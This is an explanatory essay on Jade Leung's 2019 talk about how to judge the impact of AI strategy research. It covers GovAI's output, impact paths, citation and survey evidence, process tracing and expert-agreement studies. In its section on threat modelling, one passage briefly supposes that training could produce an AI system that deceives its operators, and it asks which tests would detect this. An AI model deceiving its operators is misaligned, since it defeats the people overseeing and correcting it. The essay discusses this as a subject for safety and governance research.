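# Jade Leung on judging the impact of AI strategy research (2019)

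## AI strategy research in 2019 and why its value was in question

In *How Can We See the Impact of AI Strategy Research?*, a 2019 talk at EA Global San Francisco, Jade Leung discussed how to tell whether research on handling the arrival of very powerful AI makes a difference. EA Global is a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

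In 2019, Leung was Head of Research and Partnerships at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GovAI's profile *Jade Leung*, she had helped to found and lead the centre. She later became Governance Lead at the AI company OpenAI. Her present posts are mostly in British government. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced on 23 September that she would become Vice-Chair of that institute, a state body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Security Advisor to the government's AI Taskforce. She would also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. At the end of that month she was to give up two full-time jobs, one as the institute's Chief Technology Officer and the other advising the Prime Minister on AI.

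### What the field studied

AI strategy research is the study of how humanity should handle the arrival of very powerful AI, and is meant to inform the choices of governments, companies and others. It covers politics, economics, military affairs and ethics, and overlaps heavily with AI governance. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Allan Dafoe (2019) gave two meanings of governance. The descriptive one is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws, while the normative one is a good set of such processes, usually one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive.

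Dafoe, who directed GovAI, had earlier compared the whole field to building a new city. Someone has to study the materials, such as the price and strength of steel, which for AI means the technical inputs and their limits. Someone also has to study the politics, meaning what the developers, residents and businesses each want and where they will clash. Governance is the search for a good masterplan and for the laws and norms to support it, and policy is drafting the actual rules. People in the field used these terms inconsistently, and Leung said on the Future of Life Institute podcast *On the Governance of AI with Jade Leung* (July 2019) that she did not much want to argue over them.

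Leung distinguished governance from technical safety research, though both aim for a good transition to a world with advanced AI. Technical safety research deals with how to build the systems safely and well, and she counted everything else as governance. For example, a method for making an AI system follow its operators' intentions is a technical result, but whether a company would take the time to apply it while a rival was catching up is a strategy question. Leung studied this kind of competition because it gives firms and states a reason to take larger risks. She also stressed that laboratories, journalists and campaign groups take part in governance alongside governments, and that reputation, money and the movement of skilled staff can all shape what a company does.

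AI strategy researchers break questions that are too broad to answer directly into smaller ones. In *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*, a talk at Cambridge in February 2019, Leung (2019) asked her audience whether they would rather have the US government, Google, the Chinese government or Baidu control the technology. To answer that, a researcher can ask which of these actors is likely to develop it, and what that actor's goals, abilities and constraints are. Leung's doctoral thesis, finished the same year, examined how control over aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography had shifted between the US government, firms and researchers as each technology matured. A narrower question is how the US government could take control of AI research, such as by seizing patents, restricting publications, limiting investment or controlling exports.

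The US Department of Commerce had announced that it was exploring export controls on a group of emerging technologies that included AI. Leung, Dafoe and their colleague Sophie-Charlotte Fischer argued in an article that, judging by history, such controls were a poor tool for this purpose, and at best a niche one. Controls had worked tolerably on weapons technology that officials could physically inspect at a border, but much less well on cryptography, which is largely software. By this stage, a very broad question had become one that an official could act on.

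Other answers were more tentative. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies were better placed than governments to solve AI's collective action problems, in which everyone gains from restraint but each has a reason to defect. In the July interview, she said that company self-governance would not be enough in the end and that governments would have to turn some soft norms into law. The two positions are compatible if companies lead first and states follow, but a reader who acted on only one could easily have put effort in the wrong place.

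### The shortage of answerable questions

Few strategy questions had become as definite as the one about export controls. GovAI described the field as in its infancy in its 2018 annual report. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), the centre's research agenda, had come out only in August of that year. Leung thought the field was at least a couple of years behind technical safety research in both numbers and sophistication, and technical safety research was itself small.

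In 2017 Carrick Flynn, who managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued that the field lacked "disentanglement research". This was his own makeshift term for taking an area whose concepts, questions and methods are all still vague and breaking it into pieces that other people can study. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who also worked with Dafoe, gave the example of asking how AI might plausibly develop and how the policy implications of each path differ. AI might improve piecemeal, as industrial machinery did, or jump suddenly to systems better than people at nearly everything. Two experts can argue about a policy for years while each has a different future in mind, if no one has mapped these scenarios well. A good map would let a researcher say, for example, that the policy helps in two scenarios and fails in a third. Leung,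 who commented on Flynn's draft, suggested that a finished product might be, for instance, a model of one part of the field that sets out its variables and the links between them.

Flynn argued that each stage of AI strategy work depends on the one before. Disentanglement produces questions that ordinary researchers can tackle, their answers give strategic direction, and that direction yields policy recommendations. Only then can large numbers of people usefully work on putting policy into practice. Because disentanglement was still weak, the later stages had to wait. He could name only three or four recommendations to governments that seemed sound whatever happened: funding safety research, committing to using AI for the common good, avoiding arms races and, more tentatively, setting up joint research projects between governments. The field could not simply hire more people to do disentanglement,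 because very few seemed to have the talent for it and the only good indicator of that talent was past success. So he told most of those who wanted to help, including very able people, that they would struggle to contribute directly for now and should build up skills and influence until the direction was clear.

Some reviewers of Flynn's draft doubted that disentanglement was so central, since they thought plenty of well-defined questions were still open. Leung pointed to a missing step between strategy and implementation, in which someone compares the policy mechanisms by which a strategy might work. Probably the most damaging objection came from a reader with experience of Washington, who argued that waiting was harmful. Governments were about to make AI policy anyway, early choices are hard to undo, and researchers who waited until they were certain would leave the field to people who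 cared less about getting it right. Flynn later withdrew his endorsement of the argument, but it is still good evidence of how an insider saw the field two years before Leung's talk. It also makes the problem of impact sharper, because the work he valued most was the furthest from any decision. A map of scenarios has an effect, if at all, only through other people's research some years later.

Convergence, a new organisation for research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), made a more general case for strategy research in 2019. It defined strategy research as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal. If the goal is to reduce existential risk, strategy research covers how to divide effort among the various risks, and one conclusion might be that people should aim to reduce the competition around human-level AI. Tactics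 research covers how to pursue that aim, for example how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. Informing research supplies the facts that both need, such as how soon a given risk might arrive. Convergence warned that people who skip strategy research will still act on a strategy they haven't examined, such as trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important.

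Convergence's argument for putting more effort into strategy research depended on timing. It proposed that the value of research at each level follows an S-shaped curve as a field matures. Progress is slow while the questions are muddled, speeds up as each answer opens further questions, and slows again once the remaining questions are intractable or lack data. Because research on existential risk had a fairly settled goal but no agreed route to it, Convergence concluded that the next unit of effort should go to strategy. The reasoning is plausible, but the curve is a conjecture that Convergence did not test against any past field, and Convergence was also explaining why it had been founded.

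Information has value only if it eventually affects the world, and Convergence acknowledged that the effects of a particular strategy project are hard to trace, even after the project has ended. It thought it very likely that some projects were a waste of resources. One critic asked what sign successful research would leave if people did it in private, and concluded from the scarcity of outstanding results that either nobody was doing the work or the work was failing. It is also possible that good work was being done out of public view. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI reportedly held a fair amount of their discussion in unpublished documents, so outsiders could not have known whether good work was being done there.

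### What GovAI produced

GovAI was one of the few places that did AI strategy research full time, and its publications are the best available evidence of what that research produced in 2019. In its annual report for that year, GovAI listed a core team of seven researchers and a network of 16 affiliates and collaborators.

| Kind of output | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major report | 1 | A survey of 2,000 Americans on AI and its governance |
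| Academic publications | 9 | A model of how rising investment in a conflict shifts the balance between attack and defence |
| Opinion articles | 4 | The argument against relying on export controls for AI |
| Doctoral theses | 1 | Leung's history of control over earlier strategic technologies |
| Technical reports on its website | 2 | A study of international standards for AI research and development |

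The topics included public opinion, China's AI strategy and the social effects of AI systems that can learn from less data. One paper set out the "windfall clause", an AI company's advance promise to share its profits widely if they became extraordinarily large. In July, Leung described the clause as unusually concrete for the centre, which did very little policy advocacy. She said the centre was cautious because new rules and institutions tend to last, and she and her colleagues were not yet confident enough about which ones to recommend. She also worried that this caution had gone too far, since others would shape the rules while her community stayed away.

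These figures all measure output rather than impact, which is the difference research makes to decisions and, through them, to the world. They are also an imprecise measure of output. The survey of Americans is counted twice, as the major report and as one of the nine academic publications, and one of the opinion articles summarises a journal paper from the same list. Six of the nine publications were papers for a conference that would not meet until February 2020, so hardly any decision-maker could have used them in 2019. The count also omits Garfinkel's internal documents on the arguments for AI risk, many of which went to the centre's funder, Open Philanthropy.

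Some entries in the annual report involve policymakers more directly. Jeffrey Ding, who studied China's AI development at the centre, testified to the US Congress along with Helen Toner, and his newsletter on Chinese AI had more than 6,000 subscribers. GovAI also led a joint submission to the US government on AI standards. These are signs of access and attention, but GovAI did not record what any member of Congress or official did differently as a result.

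### Who needed an answer

One reason to question the value of AI strategy research was that its funders could have paid for technical safety work, lobbying or something unrelated to AI instead. GovAI relied on grants from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. How much priority AI deserved was also open to dispute within effective altruism. At an earlier EA Global, Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, had argued for "measured skepticism" and observed that work on AI risk was still a fairly small part of what the movement did. Research with no visible results was hard to rank for an audience used to comparing charities by their results.

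People choosing a career had more at stake than a donor with a diversified portfolio. GovAI's new fellowship drew over 250 applications, and five fellows came that summer. The other applicants had to decide whether to keep trying, retrain, or follow Flynn's advice and spend years gaining influence in government or industry while waiting for researchers to develop a strategy. That advice was good only if the research was making progress, which applicants had little way to check.

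The researchers themselves had the same difficulty. In *Jade Leung*, a Future of Life Institute profile from her GovAI years, Leung called her daily work "intentional, additional, and impactful", where "additional" presumably means that it would not have happened without her. This describes how the work felt to her, which is a poor guide to which project to start next. In the July interview she described a more usable test. She would start with the people who make the important decisions, inside AI firms or the institutions around them, and work backwards to a story of how a given piece of research would influence a decision or a decision-maker's priorities. She acknowledged that the test's main defect was its poor fit with descriptive research, which was much of what GovAI did. She could not say which decision would ever be influenced by finding out, for example, which inputs drive AI progress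 and who controls them, although she thought such work well worth doing.

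## What Leung argued in the talk

A search found no transcript or recording of the talk, so the views set out here come from Leung's July 2019 interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Framing AI Strategy* (2023), an exploratory guide to ways of approaching the subject, gives a further hint of the talk's content. It refers readers to the talk twice, once on making plans for particular actors and once on spreading ideas.

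### Starting from a decision

The interviewer, Lucas Perry, said that influencing norms, companies and governments seemed almost to require a model of the whole of human civilisation. Leung replied that she and her colleagues were regularly confused as well. She dealt with this by using the test of working backwards from a decision, and she described two groups of decision-makers. The first, made up of firms, laboratories and individual researchers, develops and deploys AI. The second shapes the conditions in which the first group works, for example by passing laws, changing what the market rewards or setting expectations about how researchers should behave.

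Her most concrete example was a firm, which has priorities and strategies for achieving them. A researcher can try to shift bad priorities or point out better ways to pursue sound ones, such as coordinating more with other developers or thinking harder about how openly to publish. The second task is probably easier, because the firm already wants the result.

To take the publishing case further than Leung did, suppose a laboratory is about to decide whether to release the full code of a new system. Its managers assume they will have a year to watch for misuse before anyone builds on the code. A researcher studies earlier releases and finds that outsiders usually needed only a few weeks to do so. If the managers read the study and believe it, they have a reason to delay the release or stage it.

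An impact path runs from a research question to a finding, then to someone's belief, a decision and an outcome. If each of the four steps between them had a 50% chance of succeeding, the whole path would succeed about one time in sixteen. A well-told story can make every step seem more likely than it is, and the person telling it is usually the one who wants to do the project.

Leung described how she expected research to influence a decision, but did not offer her test as proof of impact. Her remarks about coordination and openness illustrated what research might change, not what it had changed. The test helps a researcher choose a project, but it cannot show afterwards what the laboratory would have done without the study. Still, a researcher who writes down in advance how the study should influence the decision can easily spot some failures. If the managers never opened the study, or read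 it and released the code anyway, the researcher can tell which step failed.

Stein-Perlman described a similar procedure in the section where he recommended the talk and Leung's 2022 *Priorities in AGI governance research*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people.) The planner picks an actor that might be open to influence and works out what it could do, which of those actions would be good, what its incentives are and how to get it to act better. The planner can also start with a decision and then look for the actor.

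The step about incentives matters because a laboratory can accept a finding and still not act on it. In the example above, the managers may agree that outsiders will need only weeks, but publish anyway because they expect a rival to publish first. Leung studied this kind of competition, so she had good reason to know that informing a decision-maker is often not enough.

Stein-Perlman judged a plan by how much trying to carry it out would improve important decisions, on average across the ways things might go. By this standard, a plan with a one-in-ten chance of preventing a disaster may well be better than one that is certain to improve a minor rule. But the better plan will have no visible result nine times out of ten, so anyone who judged the two planners by their results would usually pick the wrong one.

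### Research with no decision in view

Leung exempted descriptive research from her test because she thought a better baseline would improve later work in several areas. The exemption was large, since she said a lot of governance research at that stage was descriptive. This research looked at what was already happening, which norms already existed and how to model the main actors.

She was perhaps too modest about some of this work. The research on inputs to AI progress, for instance, was meant to show who controls computing power, algorithms and skilled people, and how each is likely to change. Those findings could inform some decisions. If computing power is the main constraint and only a few companies make the necessary chips, a government that wants to monitor or slow AI development can start with those companies. If skilled people are the main constraint, it should look at immigration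 rules and research funding instead. The researcher may not know who will need the answer, or when, but can still say what kind of decision it would inform.

Leung's historical research depended on a longer argument, which started from the claim that AI is both strategic and general-purpose. A strategic technology matters for things like national security and economic leadership, and a general-purpose one can change how the economy produces things and advance many fields at once. Her thesis covered aerospace technology, biotechnology and cryptography, which plausibly had the same traits, so past conflicts and cooperation over them might show how to handle competition over AI.

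The analogy is the weak point, because technologies that share these two traits can differ in whatever determines whether a policy works. Export controls on weapons and on cryptography, for example, have had uneven results. A lesson from aerospace could easily mislead a government about AI, so someone would first have to show which of the three cases AI most resembles, and in what respect.

A sharper objection to the exemption itself comes from the essay *A lot of EA-orientated research doesn’t seem sufficiently focused on impact*, which argues that effective altruists should put more resources into research that guides action and less into abstract areas with no clear path to impact. It also calls for more effort to ensure that decision-makers receive and use the findings. The essay gives AI governance as one example, arguing that the field had too little to show for the amount of funding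 it had received in the period after the launch of ChatGPT, the OpenAI chatbot that made AI a mainstream political issue.

This is a fair challenge to Leung, because researchers can claim that almost any study improves the baseline. The ChatGPT example is less persuasive, since the essay concedes that the months after the launch were probably the wrong time for governments to regulate. A reasonable compromise would be to ask descriptive researchers to name the next question their work would help answer, even if they cannot name a decision.

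Stein-Perlman was closer to Leung's position. He thought it reasonable to expect that a clearer picture of the future would help strategy, even if the researcher had no particular goal or actor in mind. His account of threat modelling, the detailed study of how a given disaster could come about, shows one way this can happen. A technical researcher might explain how training could produce an AI system that deceives its operators. A regulator would not know what to do from that explanation alone, but a strategy researcher can use it to ask which tests would detect the deception and who could require companies to run them.

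### Whose decisions to influence

Researchers who work backwards from decisions tend to favour decision-makers they already understand. Leung worried that much of the field's effort was going into private laboratories trying to build AGI. She thought there were good reasons for this, since those laboratories were developing the technology and might be the ones to produce something very advanced. But she also suspected bias, because the laboratories were less messy to deal with than governments and employed familiar people who thought much as the researchers did. She doubted that it was wise to bet on so few organisations so early in the field's life.

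This is in tension with the earlier talk in which Leung argued that companies should lead on AI governance. She could consistently believe both that companies should lead and that researchers were paying them too much attention. But her earlier argument gave researchers a respectable reason to focus on companies, which they were already comfortable doing.

She had no definite alternative and told Perry, "I'm actually not entirely sure what I'm advocating for". She did not want everyone to join the United Nations' discussions of AI, for instance, because she thought they contained a lot of noise and very little of value. But there are plenty of options between a friendly laboratory and the UN. Stein-Perlman named national governments (particularly the American one), standard-setting bodies and the companies that supply computing power.

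Stein-Perlman also suggested looking for what he called affordances, which are actions that researchers could suggest to an actor. The most valuable are those the actor would be happy to take but would not think of unaided. He listed actions open to governments, such as regulating or nationalising companies, funding research and negotiating treaties. He also listed actions open to laboratories, such as allowing an outside audit, merging with a competitor, or committing to stop their own project and assist another.

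Leung acknowledged that such lists are limited, because a truly new idea is not something the actor already does. Finding one takes close knowledge of how the actor thinks and what it overlooks. This may be partly why researchers kept returning to the laboratories. They knew the laboratories best, so they could think of more to suggest, and their suggestions were more likely to be practical. A researcher who wanted to influence a trade ministry might have needed a year or two to learn how it worked before having anything useful to say. Leung noted that the field did not talk much about international trade, although a fair amount of its work was probably on politics.

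### Which issues and which futures

Leung also wanted researchers to choose issues by how high the stakes were, instead of dividing them into short-term and long-term concerns as people in the field often did. In particular, she looked for existing concerns whose stakes could rise as AI became more advanced. Privacy was a plausible candidate. It was already prominent, and she saw it as a small example of a larger danger, that societies would keep giving up fundamental values for efficiency or more centralised power.

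The impact of work on such issues would be easier to see. Legislators vote on privacy laws every year, and a researcher can watch what they do, whereas a decision about a system that nobody has built yet may be a long way off. But the filter is loose, since with some imagination almost any current concern can be presented as one that will grow with AI. Success would also be hard to generalise from, because improving a privacy law would give a researcher only weak evidence that anyone would listen to her about much more powerful systems.

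Stein-Perlman considered the related question of which possible futures to prepare for. As a first approximation, he assumed that research aimed at a particular future helps only if that future arrives. Researchers should then start with how likely each future is, and give extra weight to futures that they can foresee and influence and that few others are working on. He also gave extra weight to futures with a chance of success near 50 per cent, presumably because a small effort is most likely to change the outcome there. He tentatively favoured futures in which powerful AI comes soon, partly because later researchers can work on those in which it comes later.

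Leung admitted that the all-or-nothing assumption was crude, because most research is somewhat useful in many different futures. To the extent that it holds, though, much worthwhile strategy research will never have a visible effect. For example, a plan for sudden AI progress may be useless if progress is gradual, but it may still have been right to make it.

### Influence through ideas and frames

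Stein-Perlman referred to the talk a second time in a section on "memes and frames". He wrote that he knew of no great sources on their role in strategy, but pointed readers to Leung. This suggests that her talk dealt with how ideas spread, but it doesn't indicate what she concluded.

A meme, in Leung's sense, is an idea or attitude that can spread, such as the view that a certain kind of project is shameful. A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes people notice some features of it and ignore others. For example, an official who thinks of AI as a matter of national security will pay attention to what rival states are building and may hardly notice that a hiring program discriminates by race.

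Stein-Perlman thought researchers could look for ideas that would improve decisions if the right people accepted them, and then work out how to spread them. An open question was whether misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, is easier to understand as a catastrophic accident or as the behaviour of an agent that seeks power. The risk that people will misuse AI is perhaps easier to explain than either, but he thought spreading that idea might do less good.

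Leung's test is hard to apply to this sort of influence, because there is no single decision to work back from. A minister who comes to think of AI as powerful but unreliable might make many decisions slightly differently over a career, from a procurement contract to a position in treaty talks, without remembering where the idea came from. The effect could be larger than that of a report with a specific recommendation, and much harder to trace.

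Ideas can also do harm as they spread. Stein-Perlman's list of ideas that researchers might want to discourage included the belief that powerful actors have an incentive to race for highly capable AI. This belief is close to the starting point of Leung's historical research. An official who read that research might decide to seek an agreement with rival countries or to move faster than them. The research would have influenced the decision either way, but Leung wanted only the first kind of influence.

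## How the impact of strategy research can be observed

One can judge whether a piece of strategy research mattered by examining each of the four steps in its impact path separately. Each step leaves different evidence, all of which could have other explanations. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | What an observer might see | How soon | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to finding | A paper, a draft or a briefing | Months to a few years | The researcher restated what colleagues already thought |
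| Finding to belief | A reader reports a change of mind | Weeks after reading | Other reading, events in the news, politeness |
| Belief to decision | Minutes, draft laws, a changed release plan | Months to a decade or more | Lobbying, a rival's move, a choice already made |
| Decision to outcome | Fewer accidents, changed behaviour by companies | Years, or never | New technology, other rules, luck |

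Most of the difficulty is in the last two rows. In *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, several experts warn that much AI governance research may prove useless. Results take a long time to appear. Even after a government has adopted a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a given piece of research made a difference, or whether the policy was good overall. This warning also applies to the success story that opens the guide, about a research centre whose staff had work on AI ready when the US government wanted it.

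### Research that outsiders cannot see

The first step is easy to observe only if the researcher publishes, and in 2019 some researchers reportedly kept their work in private shared documents. They did this partly because they feared information hazards, meaning true information that does harm as it spreads. A detailed analysis of how a state could win a race for advanced AI might be an example. Some people in the field thought good strategy work would nearly always carry this risk, while others pointed to good published papers.

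How much an outsider can conclude from finding no results therefore depends on how likely the search was to find them. TASO's *Process tracing briefing*, an evaluation guide from a British centre for evidence on higher education, borrows the example of feeling for change in a pocket. A person who finds no coins can be confident that there are none, because the search would have found them. A search of published papers is a much weaker test of whether private work existed.

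Private work may be easier for insiders to trace, because a shared document has few readers and their comments show which of them engaged with it. But a donor without access has to rely on the researcher's own account of who read it and what they did next.

### Citations and delay

Citations in policy documents are the most easily gathered evidence that research has reached decision-makers. In *Science cited in policy documents*, Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) searched Overton, a database of policy documents from around the world, for citations to more than 18 million academic publications from 2010 to 2019. They found at least one citation for only 3.9% of the publications.

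Older work did much better. *Sci2Pol* (2025), a project on using language models to write policy briefs, summarizes these results and gives a share of 6.47% for publications from 2010 and 0.78% for those from 2019. *Overton* (2022), an analysis of the same database, reports that the works policy documents cite are about ten years old on average. That average includes old classics, so a new paper may get its first citation sooner. Still, a funder who checks after two years will probably miss most of a paper's eventual citations.

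The right benchmark for AI strategy is also unclear, because the subject falls between fields that policy documents cite at very different rates. They cited 12.34% of publications in the social sciences and humanities but only 0.93% in mathematics and computer science. Even at the higher rate, a centre with nine academic publications, as GovAI had in 2019, should expect policy documents to cite about one of them. If each paper's chances were independent, there would be a 31% chance that none were cited, so a count of zero would be weak evidence against the centre's work.

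Even when a citation does come, it is ambiguous. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) warns that policy documents may cite research for different reasons, and that Overton defines a policy document very broadly. An official might cite a paper to justify a choice a minister had already made. Research can also influence policy without being cited, for example when a researcher briefs an adviser in person. Fang and colleagues counted only publications in Web of Science, an index of academic literature, so a count like theirs would probably leave out GovAI's opinion articles, including the one on export controls. That article was closer to a decision than most of the centre's papers.

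### Asking the readers

A survey can detect influence that citations don't show. For its *2019 impact survey*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement, contacted 110 funders and other decision-makers in the areas it studied. It asked which of its work they knew, how useful they found it, and whether it had changed their beliefs or actions. None of the work concerned AI, but some of its readers, including two at the Future of Humanity Institute, might also read AI strategy research.

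Of the 47 people who replied, 27 said the work had changed their beliefs. Respondents credited it with influencing seven donations, 13 changes in research and 22 other actions that they did not specify or did not make public. Nobody reported a hiring decision or a new charity.

To check for careless answers, the survey included climate change as a placebo among its 13 areas of work. Five people said they had heard of Rethink Priorities' work on it, but none said it had changed their beliefs, which is mildly reassuring. One respondent reported an action influenced by a study that Rethink Priorities had not yet published, so either a draft had circulated or the respondent was mistaken.

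A series on nuclear weapons was probably the closest thing on the list to strategy research. Seventeen respondents had read it, and half of the 14 who rated it found it very useful. But ten said it had not changed what they did. The reported effects were one donation, two changes in research and one other action.

The figure of 57% with changed beliefs also depends heavily on who replied. If the work changed no minds among those who did not reply, the share would be 25% of the people contacted. Rethink Priorities cautioned against taking the precise results too seriously, partly because some respondents mattered far more than others, and one large donor who changed course could outweigh everyone else in the sample.

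Surveys provide little evidence about what would have happened without the research, since readers may not know what they would have learned elsewhere. One respondent said that the research had not changed their mind but had saved them a lot of time looking for the information. That is a benefit, but it suggests that the respondent would have reached much the same beliefs later anyway.

### Tracing one decision

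Evaluators usually see attribution as "a mirage" because policy emerges from negotiation among many people, according to *Say it with confidence* (2025), an essay from On Think Tanks, a group that advises policy research organisations. An earlier On Think Tanks article complains that people who try to measure influence rarely ask what would have happened without the study. A policymaker might have made the same choice without any evidence.

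In *Clearing the fog*, Befani, D'Errico and colleagues (2016) suggested that evaluators establish whether a clearly defined process of change took place, instead of trying to estimate a project's net effect on a policy. In their method, process tracing, evaluators break a claim of influence into steps and look for evidence that would be likely if the claim were true and unlikely otherwise. IIED's *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017) describes how the research institute used process tracing to assess whether a Ugandan conservation group had influenced the national wildlife authority's policy on sharing revenue from gorilla-tourism permits.

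3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations in international development, works in a similar way. Its staff start with a tip-off, such as a government report that mentions a study, and sketch how the study might have contributed, step by step. They then list the evidence they would expect to see if the claim were true and the evidence they would love to see, such as minutes, draft policies or an official's testimony. Colleagues review the list to catch claims that are too broad. In one case, a 2015 government report suggested that an evaluation had informed pollution regulations in India, but the changes did not quite match the evaluation's recommendations. 3ie claimed an impact only after finding that, years later, other decision-makers had cited the evaluation in their own policies.

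In a hoop test, an evaluator looks for evidence they would expect to see if a claim were true. Its absence counts heavily against the claim, but its presence proves little. A "smoking gun" strongly supports an explanation when present, while its absence only weakens the explanation, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods. Evidence that confirms one explanation and also rules out the others is rarely available.

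An invented example shows how much the kind of evidence matters. Suppose a paper recommends a law, and an evaluator starts out 50% confident that the paper mattered, in the sense that it influenced the people who wrote the law or voted on it. The law has a 0.7 chance of passing if the paper mattered and a 0.6 chance if it did not. The law passes. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the probability that the paper mattered is now

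(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.54.

The evaluator has learned very little, because the law was likely to pass either way. But suppose the law also copies the paper's distinctive wording. The chance that a law passes with that wording is 0.35 if the paper mattered and 0.05 if it did not, since the drafters could have found the words elsewhere. The probability that the paper mattered is then

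(0.5 × 0.35) / (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.88.

If the law had passed without the wording, the same calculation would have lowered the evaluator's confidence to about 39%.

The answer also depends on the starting belief. A sceptical funder who began at 10% would reach only about 44% after seeing the copied wording, so the funder and the evaluator could read the same law and still disagree. Writing down their starting beliefs before looking at the evidence would help.

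Even if it were certain that the paper mattered, its effect on the law's passage would be small. In this example, it raised the chance of passage only from 60% to 70%. The copied wording may just show that someone used the paper to draft a law that would have passed anyway. 3ie acknowledges that its method has a similar limit. It can establish that a study affected a decision, but not by how much, so it cannot rank studies by their effect.

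It is even harder to observe whether the law did any good if its purpose is to prevent a rare disaster. Suppose the law, if it works, cuts the annual chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 90% if the law works and 82% if it does nothing. An observer who was initially 50% confident that the law worked would be only about 53% confident after ten years without a disaster. She would learn more from indirect evidence, such as whether companies complied and whether inspectors caught dangerous systems.

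Interviews can help establish what would have happened without the research, because insiders sometimes know what they were about to do before they read it. The 2025 On Think Tanks essay describes a shift to this view after dozens of interviews about an alliance for health research hosted by the World Health Organization. Many interviewees said particular changes would not have happened without the alliance. The essay argues that evaluators should accept such testimony as evidence of impact when it comes from a varied and well-informed group.

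That seems reasonable, but the witnesses had played central parts in the events they described, and some of the successes were careers that the alliance's grants or contacts had helped, so they had reasons to be generous. An official might have a reason to understate a researcher's influence, since it can be embarrassing to admit that an outsider supplied the idea. Testimony is most convincing when it matches a document from the time, such as an earlier draft that lacked the researcher's proposal.

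### Judging research before the results arrive

All of these methods come too late for a researcher who has to choose a project now. Researchers usually rely on demand from their peers instead. One doctoral researcher in AI governance, who had spent about two and a half years at the Future of Humanity Institute, advised newcomers to write out at least ten project ideas, ask someone senior to pick the best few, and then notice which ones excite people, much as a start-up tests early versions of a product on customers. The same researcher spent a day in 2019 cataloguing Twitter reactions to OpenAI's language model GPT-2, found colleagues surprisingly keen on the result, and turned it into a case study for the doctorate.

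Interest from other researchers can appear within days, but they are often not the people making the decisions. They also favour questions that the field already likes. One critic of the advice thought that physicists could have laid the foundations of quantum computing much sooner if their elders had not discouraged students from asking what quantum mechanics means. The reply was that most beginners' ideas are bad, often because they do not know the existing work. Both could be true, in which case peer demand would be a good filter for most projects but a poor one for the few most original.

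Its value also depends on whether experts agree about what is worth doing. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this for technical safety research in *TASTE*. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for empirical projects. Each proposal went to two pairs of researchers, who scored it alone and then again after discussing it with their partner. Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair.

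Before any discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, which is about what would be expected by chance. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards, but agreement was 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points out of five, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. A more conventional measure gave 83%, but it covered only 50 of the pairs.

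Experts agreed fairly well on clear cases, but many cases were unclear. The most common cause of disagreement in the discussions, at 23%, was differing expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently, and 17% from one researcher misreading the proposal. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which may partly explain the misreadings.

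The study did not test governance research, where experts could easily agree less because they would also have to predict how politicians and companies will behave. Agreement is also only a proxy for being right, because the test measured which proposals researchers preferred, and a preferred project can still fail.

Even a project that every expert likes may lose its value if someone else does the work before anyone needs it. In 2026 some AI strategy researchers argued for this reason that many questions about the later stages of AI development should be postponed. They expected AI systems and wider human attention to increase the capacity for strategy research a hundredfold, perhaps in about five years (their range was 1.5 to 15). A paper written today on how to divide up resources in space, for instance, would be a tiny part of the work available when someone had to decide. They preferred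 questions that people will have to answer sooner, such as how to adapt a society's checks and balances to AI.

An early paper might have had little effect on a decision if later researchers would have reached its conclusion without it, well before the decision. Citations would not reveal this counterfactual problem, because those researchers might still cite the paper faithfully.

One critic accepted the logic but thought uncertainty weakened it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that others will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that they will do almost none. Early work then keeps about half its expected value. Since some questions are more than twice as valuable as others, a question about the distant future could still be the best to study now. If the chance of extensive later work were 90%, early work would keep only about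 a tenth of its value.

The critic thought such a high probability would rarely be justified. Outsiders might lack access to the best AI systems, ideas might need years to spread before a decision, and AI might become good at engineering long before it became good at philosophy. The proponents agreed with the arithmetic but found 90% easier to believe. They also thought researchers should ask how much influence they would have in the futures where the help doesn't arrive.

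The results for AI models in TASTE partly support the critic. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the researchers' preferences on only 60% of the pairs, and other models that led on general tests of AI agents did about as well as chance.

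## What became of the early work

### The Windfall Clause

Of GovAI's early proposals, the windfall clause is the easiest to track, because a company either signs one or doesn't. According to the reference page *Windfall Clause*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea and GovAI developed it. Cullen O'Keefe presented it at EA Global in June 2019, and he and his colleagues published a full report in 2020.

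The clause would be binding but would apply only to unprecedented profits. As a hypothetical example, a company might promise to donate half of any annual profit above $1 trillion. It would owe nothing on a profit of $100 billion and $200 billion on a profit of $1.4 trillion. The promise costs little while such profits seem remote, so it is best to ask for it early.

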